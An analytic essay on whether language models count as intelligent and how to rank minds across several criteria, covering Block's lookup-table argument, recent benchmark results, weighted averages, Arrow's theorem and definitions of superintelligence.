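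The machine can talk sensibly for an hour about anything, but it only matches and copies. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to whichever member of the team thought of it. He compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones plays second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his other game.

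Block accepts that beings unlike us could be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work quite differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument is only that at least one way of producing sensible replies is not intelligent. He also thinks that if engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it went on to show would belong to the machine and not to its makers.

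One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block considers an estimate that 10¹⁵ twenty-word sentences make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the particles in the universe. He replies that a claim about what intelligence is must hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. A defender could add that the replies must not depend on such an explosion of possibilities, but would then be setting a condition on the inner process and so conceding Block's point that behaviour alone is not enough.

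McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies with a thought experiment. Suppose that scientists one day write a program that works as a human mind does. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating its answers in advance and storing them. If they did this for every possible hour of conversation, the result would be a table like Block's, although no team had thought up the replies. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, we should say the same of the faster version. This makes it harder to dismiss every such table as no more intelligent than a toaster. But it also makes a table's intelligence depend on how the table was made, so it does not restore the idea that printed replies are enough to judge intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the nature of the linguistic behaviour of Block's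 machine, not its inner process, shows it to be unintelligent.

### What goes on inside a language model

Block's example shows that the inner process can matter, but a language model is too small to be Block's machine. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, mention a rumour that GPT-4 had well over a trillion (10¹²) parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model of that size could store almost none of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Maudlin replies that language models simply prove that an unintelligent system with good output can be much smaller than the universe. But that assumes they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

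The realistic worry is that a model copies some of its answers. If it saw an exam question and its answer during training, it may repeat the answer, like a student who found the answer key online. Millière and Buckner therefore propose starting from the hypothesis that a model only looks things up, and testing it against the evidence. They concluded that GPT-4 was more than a look-up table because it could combine patterns from its training into something new.

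Researchers have since looked inside the models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes work on Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier model from the company Anthropic. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages, or when the model processed a picture of it. The pattern reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. This showed that the pattern helped to produce the model's talk of the bridge.

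Beckmann and Queloz also discuss "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. The network usually becomes simpler at that point, like a pupil who learns to add and no longer needs a memorised list of sums, which makes it very unlike Block's tape. But Beckmann and Queloz stress that memorised fragments and crude shortcuts remain in the models alongside the better methods, so the right verdict may differ from task to task.

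Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that no such findings are needed. We know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text, he says, and since this explains their behaviour, we have no reason to add intelligence to the explanation. However, knowing what engineers trained a network to do doesn't tell us how the network does it. By the same reasoning, we would also have no reason to call a chess player intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained how the player's brain produces a move, yet we would say they had explained the player's intelligence.

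A better reason for caution is that people and models can reach the same answers in different ways. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) describes an experiment in which both judged how reliable news sources were. Their final verdicts often matched, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts. That is a weakness in the models' judgment, and researchers can detect it from behaviour by asking for more than the final verdict.

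Maudlin's argument is strongest for fluent conversation, which engineers trained the models to imitate. Salvaggio makes a related complaint that building and judging a system with the same tests is circular. Both points are much weaker when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved, because there was no human answer to imitate.

The philosopher P.D. Magnus doubts that the question has a single answer. In *Turing cycles* he calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. This is plausible, but useful only if we can say what those senses are.

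### The evidence in December 2026

The most telling evidence on adaptability comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the aim and achieve it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, which suggests that a model's adaptability still depends partly on the software around it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up.

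The evidence for reasoning is stronger still. On December 2, as the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by an internal Claude model that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved way of turning and stretching a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space) maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The model constructed an operator that doesn't, proving that the answer is no, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the proof.

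Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discounted earlier AI proofs for two reasons: some of the problems were still open only because they were obscure, and the models had mainly recombined known techniques. The invariant subspace problem, however, was famous, and mathematicians had worked on it for decades. The proof may also combine known techniques, but most human proofs do too.

Language models are less impressive at controlling a body. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a language model, but the body was simulated and not its own, and failing at 39% of simple physical tasks would count as an impairment in a person.

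The evidence on learning from experience is mixed. Doing well on ARC-AGI-3 requires learning how each environment works, so the models clearly learn during a task. But GPT-5 scored 0 in 2025 for keeping what it had learned. A released model's parameters usually stay the same while people use it, so it can keep new information only in the text it is working on or in notes that other software saves and shows it later.

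### Three methods, one case

In the earlier family-resemblance table, the language model shared four features with a competent adult: language, abstract problems, many kinds of task and looking ahead. The new results make those similarities much closer and add a weak one in handling objects. They also make the models less similar to things we contrast with intelligence, such as recitation, since a model cannot recite a proof that does not exist yet. Calling the models intelligent is therefore easier to justify than it was a year ago, though the method still permits this without requiring it.

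The cluster account gives a firmer answer. The next table uses the ten criteria from the survey by Højer and colleagues, each weighted by the share of researchers who called it important. The scores are based on two readings of the present evidence instead of the researchers' opinions of the models. A criterion gets 1 if the models meet it, ½ if they partly meet it and 0 if they don't.

| Criterion | Weight | Sceptical reading | Favourable reading |
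|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 0.86 | ½ | 1 |
| Adaptability | 0.83 | ½ | 1 |
| Reasoning | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge acquisition | 0.79 | 0 | ½ |
| Problem solving | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |
| Planning | 0.70 | ½ | 1 |
| Perception | 0.63 | ½ | 1 |
| Goal achievement | 0.55 | ½ | 1 |
| Interaction with environment | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| Embodiment | 0.23 | 0 | ½ |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.51** | **0.92** |

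The models pass the earlier threshold of one half on both readings, though only just on the sceptical one. On the three most popular criteria, they score 0.66 on the sceptical reading. They now do better on these three criteria than on the full list, whereas they did worse in the earlier calculation from researchers' opinions. Reasoning and adaptability used to be the main reasons for doubt, but the remaining doubts are mostly about lasting knowledge and having a body.

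A rule that intelligence requires lasting learning would wrongly exclude Henry Molaison. A sceptic could count the 27 years in which he learned normally before his operation, but a language model also learned a great deal in training, before its parameters were fixed. The sceptic would then need a further reason to count Molaison's earlier learning but not the model's.

The prototype account leaves the most room for doubt. The models closely match parts of the public's ideal of an intelligent person, especially verbal ability and logical problem solving. But they are also very untypical, since no person can settle a famous problem in mathematics and then forget having done so by the next conversation. How much this matters depends on the weight a judge gives to each difference. A small change in judged similarity can turn a probable no into a probable yes. On the scale used to illustrate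 Hampton's model, a similarity of 55 out of 100 gives a membership of 0.28, while 65 gives 0.72.

All three methods allow us to call the models intelligent, and none supports a flat no based on what the models can do. They also agree about where the models are weakest. If "intelligent" means able to reason, solve new problems and adapt to unfamiliar tasks, the best models of December 2026 are intelligent and no longer a borderline case, so Magnus's answer should be yes. If it also includes learning throughout life, pursuing one's own ends and thinking in something like the human way, the answer is still no or unclear. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which sense is correct, so a supervaluationist who accepts both would still call the models borderline, but far more because of the choice between meanings than because of doubts about their ability.

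### When a machine meets a criterion

Supporters of AI often complain that critics drop a criterion for intelligence as soon as a machine meets it. Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer talking about poetry to playing. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hardly anyone now thinks skill at chess is enough to make a program intelligent.

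That change was reasonable, because people had valued chess mainly as a sign of wider abilities. Cue validity, the measure that Rosch and Mervis discuss, can illustrate this. Suppose there are 100 chess masters, all intelligent. Master-level chess then has a cue validity of 100/100, or 1. If 300 programs learn to play as well but cannot learn, talk or plan anything else, the figure drops to 100/400, or 0.25. Chess remains a good sign of intelligence in a child, because in people it still tends to go with other abilities.

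The same calculation lowers the weight of chess only if we already count the 300 programs as unintelligent. The other criteria justify this for narrow chess programs. But someone who assumes from the start that no machine is intelligent can use the calculation to lower the weight of any ability, including reasoning, as soon as a machine acquires it. We therefore need a reason for lowering a weight other than that a machine has met the criterion.

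There is good reason to discount a result if the answers were in the training data or a simple shortcut was enough to produce them. It is also fair to point out that GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% depended on a special set-up. But it would be an evasion to say, only after seeing the scores, that adapting to unfamiliar situations was never important to intelligence. Reasoning is even harder to drop as a criterion because it is part of intelligence and not just a sign of it, so anyone who stops counting it in machines would also have to stop counting it in people.

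People can also lower the threshold. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which originally required robust performance in unfamiliar settings, until existing models met it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compared several kinds of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported a strong claim that AGI had arrived only under definitions based on performance, not under those based on a human psychological profile or on efficiency in learning new skills. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who checks it and who may revise it. A company that sells models has an interest in a low threshold, while a professional whose work they threaten has an interest in a high one. These interests don't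 make a definition wrong, but they are good reasons to settle the criteria before the next results arrive. For example, someone who thinks that ARC-AGI-3 was too easy can describe a harder test now and say what they would conclude if a model passed it.

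## Ranking by many criteria: when one thing is more intelligent than another

People can often say which of two things is more intelligent without deciding whether either is intelligent, but the comparison becomes difficult when one is ahead on some criteria and behind on others.

### Comparisons that need no weights

One thing dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the ten-ability table of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, because it scores higher on seven abilities and the same on memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. GPT-5 therefore has the higher weighted average whatever the weights, as long as at least one of those seven abilities has a weight above zero. A judge who cares mostly about mathematics and one who cares mostly about hearing would both rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.

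Some rules fail to respect dominance. The geometric mean and the minimum are 0 for both models, so both rules rank the models as equal. The linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed that a person is intelligent if they reach the standard on enough dimensions, and has tentatively suggested that whoever reaches it on more dimensions is more intelligent. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, object that counting this way can rank two people as equal even when one is better on every dimension. Suppose the standard is 50 out of 100 on each of three dimensions. Someone who scores 90, 90 and 20 reaches it twice, and so does someone who scores 70, 70 and 10. Counting may be good enough for classifying people, but it discards information needed to compare them.

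Dominance also depends on which criteria are on the list. Adding a single criterion on which GPT-4 did better would end GPT-5's dominance, and this is more likely the longer the list is. If people's scores on ten abilities were unrelated, one person would dominate the other in only one out of 512 randomly chosen pairs.

### Comparisons that depend on the weights

Suppose three programs have these scores out of 100.

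| Program | Reasoning | Planning | Lasting learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 10 |

A dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. With equal weights, A leads B by 66.7 to 63.3. If lasting learning counts double, B leads by 65 to 55. If lasting learning gets a share *w* of the weight, and reasoning and planning split the rest equally, A's average is 90 − 70*w* and B's is 60 + 10*w*. The averages are equal when *w* is 0.375, so A leads below that value and B leads above it.

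This turning point is more informative than either pair of averages, because two people who disagree about A and B can now argue about whether lasting learning deserves more than 37.5% of the weight. They also have to agree on this kind of average, since the geometric mean puts B ahead by 63.2 to 54.5 even with equal weights.

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a range. The economist Amartya Sen, in his work on measuring inequality, kept only the comparisons that came out the same on every acceptable measure. Suppose everyone accepts that lasting learning should get between 30% and 50% of the weight. At 30%, A scores 69, B 63 and C 52. At 50%, A scores 55, B 65 and C 40. Each score changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. A and B both score higher than C across the whole range, but A is ahead of B at 30% and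 behind it at 50%.

The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs and leaves others unordered. It puts B above C, whereas dominance could not rank B above C because C is better at reasoning and planning. A wider range of weights leaves more pairs unordered. If every weighting were acceptable, including one that gave all the weight to a single criterion, B would no longer rank above C.

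### Unordered is not the same as equal

A and B are not equally intelligent, even though neither ranks above the other. If they were equal, improving A by 1 point on every criterion would put it ahead. But B still leads by 65 to 56 when lasting learning gets half the weight, so B and the improved A are unordered too.

The philosopher Ruth Chang makes a similar argument about creativity in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002). Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. They aren't equally creative either, because a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo. Chang argues that the two are still comparable. Mozart was plainly more creative than a talentless sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that leads from the talentless one to Michelangelo. Chang doubts that such a small improvement could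 turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides more, less and equally creative.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden are more sympathetic to the idea that such comparisons are vague. On their account, "A is more intelligent than B" is determinately true only if it is true on every admissible way of combining the criteria. It may be determinate that one of the two is at least as intelligent as the other, but not determinate which. They support this with a sorites series for "healthier", and a similar series can be built for A and B. B's scores for reasoning and planning stay at 60, while its score for lasting learning rises one point at a time from 0 to 100. A is ahead on every weighting in the range above while that score is below 50, and B is ahead on every weighting once it passes 90. In between,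 the order depends on the weights. Since nobody would insist that the acceptable range is exactly 30% to 50%, there is no exact point at which B catches up.

Chang's series of sculptors also looks like a sorites, so vagueness may explain her case. She replies that settling a borderline case of baldness by stipulation leaves no real question open, whereas tossing a coin over Mozart and Michelangelo would not answer who was more creative. It is hard to say whether vagueness or Chang's account fits A and B better. A company that chooses weights for its own purposes answers its own question, but it may still wonder which program is really more intelligent. On either account, it would be a mistake to report a tie.

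### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out. D’Ambrosio and Hedden apply the theorem to adjectives such as "healthy" and "intelligent", with criteria in place of voters. Each criterion supplies a ranking, and a rule has to turn these rankings into an overall one. The conditions then become:

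1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. If one thing is higher than another on every criterion, it is higher overall.
3. The overall order of two things depends only on how those two do on the criteria, and not on how any third thing does.
4. No criterion is a dictator, meaning that whatever is higher on that criterion is always higher overall.

Arrow also assumed that the rule uses only the order of things on each criterion, not the size of the differences, and that it produces a complete ranking without circles. If there are at least three things to rank, no rule can meet all these conditions, because any rule that meets the others must have a dictator. If reasoning were the dictator, a program that reasoned slightly better than a person would be more intelligent than that person even if it could do nothing else.

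Two familiar voting methods illustrate the problem. The first ranks one thing above another if it does better on most criteria. Suppose three programs rank, from best to worst, P, Q, R for reasoning; Q, R, P for planning; and R, P, Q for learning. P beats Q on two of the three criteria, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so the method gives no consistent order.

The second method is to give points for each place, which avoids circles but violates the third condition. Suppose four programs get 3, 2, 1 or 0 points on each criterion. P comes first and Q second on reasoning and planning, while Q comes first and P last on learning. Q wins 7 to 6. If the other two programs then become worse than P at learning, P moves up to second place there and wins 8 to 7, although neither P nor Q has changed.

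We can avoid the theorem by giving up one of its assumptions. If the ranking need not be complete, we can order things only when one dominates the other, but that leaves very many pairs unordered. If the ranking may contain cycles, we can place one thing above another when it does better on most criteria. But this gives every criterion equal weight, and the reason for weighting voters equally is fairness, which doesn't apply to criteria. We could also drop the requirement that the rule handle every combination of rankings. D'Ambrosio and Hedden mention that a person with extremely high verbal intelligence is unlikely to have extremely poor spatial reasoning. But the abilities of AI systems can be far more uneven, and versions of the theorem hold even for some restricted sets of combinations.

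They prefer to use the size of the differences. For example, A might lead B by 30 points on each of two criteria and trail by 50 on the third. If a judge can compare these differences, a weighted sum can meet all four conditions. But many sets of weights would do so, and the conditions don't determine which set to use. So "more intelligent" can be coherent, but comparisons that use it are often vague.

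### Criteria with different kinds of scale

Comparing differences is harder when the criteria use different kinds of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss three kinds:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as a teacher's grading of essays as poor, fair or good.
- An interval scale also gives meaningful differences, but its zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.
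- A ratio scale has a real zero. A person who can repeat eight digits from memory can repeat twice as many as someone who manages four.

Suppose Clara writes good essays and can repeat four digits, while David writes fair essays and can repeat six. If we score poor, fair and good as 1, 2 and 3 and add the number of digits, David leads 8 to 7. But the grades only rank the essays, so 1, 2 and 5 would represent them just as well, and then Clara leads 9 to 8.

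One remedy, which Hedden and Nebel call "dumbing down", is to treat the digit counts as only a ranking too. But then a memory for sixty digits would compare no better with Clara's than a memory for six. The opposite remedy, "smarting up", turns the grades into numbers that carry more information than a ranking, for instance by counting how many other people write worse essays. This is somewhat arbitrary, and it again makes the order of Clara and David depend on other people.

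The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved a theorem that seems to rule out any satisfactory remedy. Suppose the criteria fall into groups with different kinds of scale, and scores can't be compared between groups. Suppose also that a rule gives a complete ranking, meets conditions similar to Arrow's, and never reverses a clear order because of a tiny change. Then the rule must rank by one group alone, without using the others even to break ties.

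Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on confusing a change in units with a change in the things measured. If every number in a table of lengths doubles, the objects may have become twice as long, or someone may have started measuring in half-inches. A ranking should not depend on the unit, but it may well depend on the actual lengths. Hedden and Nebel therefore apply the rule to the abilities themselves, such as repeating six digits or writing fair essays, rather than to numbers. A judge can then say that the step from fair to good essays is worth three extra digits, which puts Clara ahead whatever numbers stand for the grades, or that it is worth only one, which puts David ahead. Hedden and Nebel do not defend any particular rule, and suspect that no single method suits every concept. They show that an overall ranking by intelligence can make sense, but a judge still has to defend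 a claim about how much of one ability makes up for another.

### Why people are easier to rank

Weights matter less for ranking people because, as Thorndike noted, their abilities tend to go together. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that later researchers have found the same across many tests and populations. The weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of it. Psychologists call the general factor behind such results *g*. Estimates of *g* from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so people rank in nearly the same order whichever set they take.

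Suppose ten abilities all correlate at 0.5 with one another, in which case the first component accounts for 55% of the variation. One judge adds up five of the abilities, and another adds up the other five. Although the judges have no criterion in common, their totals correlate at 0.83. If the scores are normally distributed, the judges will agree about which of two randomly chosen people is more intelligent in about 81% of pairs. If the abilities were unrelated, the judges would agree in only half. With the correlated abilities, one person would dominate the other in about 18% of pairs, compared with one in 512 for unrelated abilities.

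Psychologists disagree about why the scores correlate. Spearman thought a single mental energy contributed to them all, while Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. The disagreement hardly matters for ranking people, because the totals agree whichever explanation is right.

But the correlations don't allow comparisons between different kinds of thing. Krakauer mentions evidence for a general factor in mice. That evidence doesn't put mice and people on the same scale. People with long arms tend to have long feet, and the same may be true of kangaroos. But a kangaroo has shorter arms than a man and longer feet, so we can't use either correlation to decide which is bigger overall.

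### Whether the abilities of AI models go together

AI models' scores on standard tests also correlate, often more strongly than people's do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73. In David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's 2024 study of 591 language models, one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar analysis of 156 models on ten widely used tests, in which one factor accounted for 75%. Most ways of weighting these tests would therefore put most of the models in roughly the same order.

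Part of the reason is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer analysed 19 models that had scores on all five tests in a set covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. After he removed the effect of release date, it still accounted for 77%, so progress over time does not fully explain the correlations.

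Krakauer also thinks models are becoming more specialised. On four of the tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length arrived. But the later figure comes from only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores would typically give a figure above 50%. Several of the tests had also become too easy to separate the best models, which weakens correlations whether or not the models have specialised.

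He found further signs of specialisation by removing the general factor and looking at what remained. Competition mathematics then correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, but most other pairs of tests correlated negatively. The negative correlations are weak evidence of a trade-off. When five tests contribute almost equally to the general factor, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive pairs are better evidence of specialisation, since removing the factor would not by itself produce them.

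These studies also can't detect a weakness that all the models share. If every model scored 0 for keeping what it learns, those scores wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything. The models would still be easy to rank against one another, but the ranking wouldn't show how they compare with a crow that remembers where it hid its food.

### Ability profiles

Another drawback of statistical factors is that they depend on which models and tests the researchers include. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the factors found in language models changed within a few months as new models appeared. They fixed 18 scales in advance for their evaluation method, ADeLe, which *Nature* published in April 2026. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five for areas of knowledge,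 and two for how unusual and how long a task is.

The researchers had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 test questions on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. This score doesn't depend on how other models do, so adding a new model can't change how two existing models rank.

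Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason step by step raised scores for logic, work with quantities, abstraction and understanding other minds. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that strengths and weaknesses varied with size, reasoning method and model family. A small model trained to reason may therefore be ahead of a larger one on logic but behind on knowledge, just as A was ahead of B on two criteria and behind on the third. Such pairs can occur even when abilities correlate strongly overall. The models in the study are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

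For someone with a particular task, a profile may be more useful than a ranking. Zhou and colleagues predict that a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is below the level required and its strength in the third doesn't help. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that a moderate set of basic capabilities may apply to people, animals and machines. If so, profiles could eventually allow comparisons between a crow and a program, though the current questions are all text. A judge who wanted an overall ranking would still have to decide whether one level of logic is worth one level of knowledge.

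### Comparing generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to stop ranking models by intelligence and compare their generality instead. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

*E*(*M*) = *q*₁*f*₁ + *q*₂*f*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*f*ₙ,

where *f* is how well the model does a task and *q* is how likely the task is to come up. The definition doesn't assume that a hidden quality called intelligence explains the performance, or that there is a fixed set of tasks that every intelligent thing should master. Dhar and colleagues allow that intelligence may exist, but they argue that overlapping demands between tasks could explain the correlations without it.

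They also present evidence that models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles than on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This difference is a good reason not to choose a writing assistant by its puzzle scores, but it is weaker evidence against ranking models by intelligence, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout.

Two models may have the same average although one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at some trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues recognise this and introduce a second measure, 1/*S*, where *S* is how widely a model's successes spread over levels of difficulty. This works for models that succeed equally often, because the one that reliably does everything up to a certain level scores higher, but it is badly misleading if used alone. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond, while another solves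 every task up to difficulty 10. By their formula, the first is about eleven times as general, although the second can do everything the first can and much more.

The first definition is safer, but it still depends on weights, because the likelihoods of the tasks act as weights. If reasoning and planning tasks are equally common, and A and B succeed at the rates in the earlier table, then A is more general than B when fewer than 37.5% of the tasks call for lasting learning. An employer can count how often such tasks come up in a particular job, which is better than guessing at weights, but nobody has a similar list of the tasks that intelligence in general is for.

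## Judging the claim that machines are more intelligent than humans

Some comparisons don't depend on how anyone weights different abilities, and most of the best-known claims that machines will surpass people are of this kind. In 1965 the statistician I.J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes both definitions and criticises the view of intelligence behind them.

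Good's definition is close to dominance, but stricter. To dominate a person, a machine only has to match that person on every criterion and do better on at least one. Good's machine has to do far better than everyone on every criterion. It must beat the best mathematician at mathematics, the best novelist at writing and the best diplomat at negotiating.

Suppose each of these specialists scores 95 out of 100 in their own field and 60 in the other two, while a machine scores 90 in all three. The machine has a higher weighted average than any of the specialists, unless a specialist's own field gets more than about 86% of the weight. But it isn't ultraintelligent, because each specialist beats it in their own field. A machine could therefore be more intelligent overall than anyone who has ever lived and still fail Good's test.

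Bostrom's definition allows a few exceptions, so it needs a list of domains, but the domains hardly need weighting. The result can still depend on how someone divides up the list. If a machine is far ahead in 19 out of 20 domains, and the exception is manual skill, it is ahead in 95% of them. If someone splits manual skill into cooking, carpentry, sewing, drawing and surgery, the same machine is ahead in 19 out of 24, or 79%, which hardly counts as "virtually all".

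The definition also doesn't specify which humans to compare the machine with. Wilks (2019) quotes another of Bostrom's definitions, which refers to "the best current human minds", but Bostrom conceded that this definition was vague. A machine may greatly exceed an average adult in nearly every domain without greatly exceeding the best person in any.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

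The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in a *Wired* essay, *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), also published on his website as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He thinks people wrongly picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses higher up and future machines above them. If it were a ladder, it should be possible to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, but nobody has found a scientific way to do so. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at most other things.

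*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that one thing can be more intelligent than another by being better in every dimension. It compares this to baseball, where a centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit both accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at each of these, and so is a better centre fielder, however many skills the position involves.

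This reply is right about meaning. A reader objected in a comment below it that we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence. That is a real difficulty, but it matters only if different lists of skills give different results. If a machine beat people on the public's list of criteria, the researchers' list and every other list anyone seriously proposed, nobody would need to choose between the lists.

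Kelly also predicts that no single machine will ever do everything better than people. He points out that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. His prediction may be true, but it doesn't fit well with his first claim, because "better than humans at everything" must have a meaning if it will never be true of any machine.

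He predicts this because engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't match specialised ones. But the claim compares machines with people, and a general-purpose machine could be worse than specialised machines and still better than people. A family car, for example, is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but it is faster than any person and can carry more.

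### Larger than a human

On 1 April 2017, three weeks before Kelly's essay, a group of AI researchers and philosophers published a parody of arguments like his. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) gives seven "proofs" that no machine can ever be larger than a human.

Garfinkel and colleagues argue in one proof that "human-level largeness" has no meaning. It could refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, so they conclude that any future machine will be larger than people on some and smaller on others. They admit in a footnote that some machines, such as lamp posts, already seem to exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

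A cargo ship is larger than a person even though size has several dimensions, so having several dimensions cannot be enough to make a comparison meaningless. The ship exceeds the person in height, length, width, volume and weight. The person has a higher ratio of height to length, but that ratio measures proportions, not size. A claim that one thing exceeds another on every criterion therefore needs a list of criteria that count towards the word in question, and a sceptic can't refute the claim by inventing irrelevant ones.

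The comparison with size is less helpful when a machine is ahead on some criteria and behind on others. Height, length and width can all be measured in metres, and multiplying them is a natural way to combine them into a volume. Reasoning and memory have no common unit, and nothing comparable to volume combines them. The parody therefore doesn't resolve the doubt of someone who accepts that a machine could be more intelligent than people by being better at everything, but doubts that a machine better at only some things could be.

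Size also has hard cases. A hollow metal lamp post might be 6 metres tall and weigh 60 kilograms, while a man is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 80. Some people would call the lamp post larger because it is taller, and others would call it smaller because it weighs less. They know all the measurements but disagree about which matters, as people do about an uneven mind. Anyone judging machine intelligence has to find out whether a given machine compares with people as the ship does or as the lamp post does.

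Another of the proofs is that machines will never *truly* be large, because no physical measurement captures a second kind of largeness, the kind people mean by "larger than life". It seems to mock critics who say that a machine with every human ability would still lack real intelligence. This joke is less fair than the one about measures, because "larger than life" is plainly a figure of speech, while Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, gives a serious reason to think that intelligence involves more than good results.

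### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully than Kelly. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weight them. Someone could build a formula, even one that penalized serious gaps, and calculate that a system's intelligence was 3.56 according to "Model X". But another model, "Model Y", would always be about as plausible and give a very different result.

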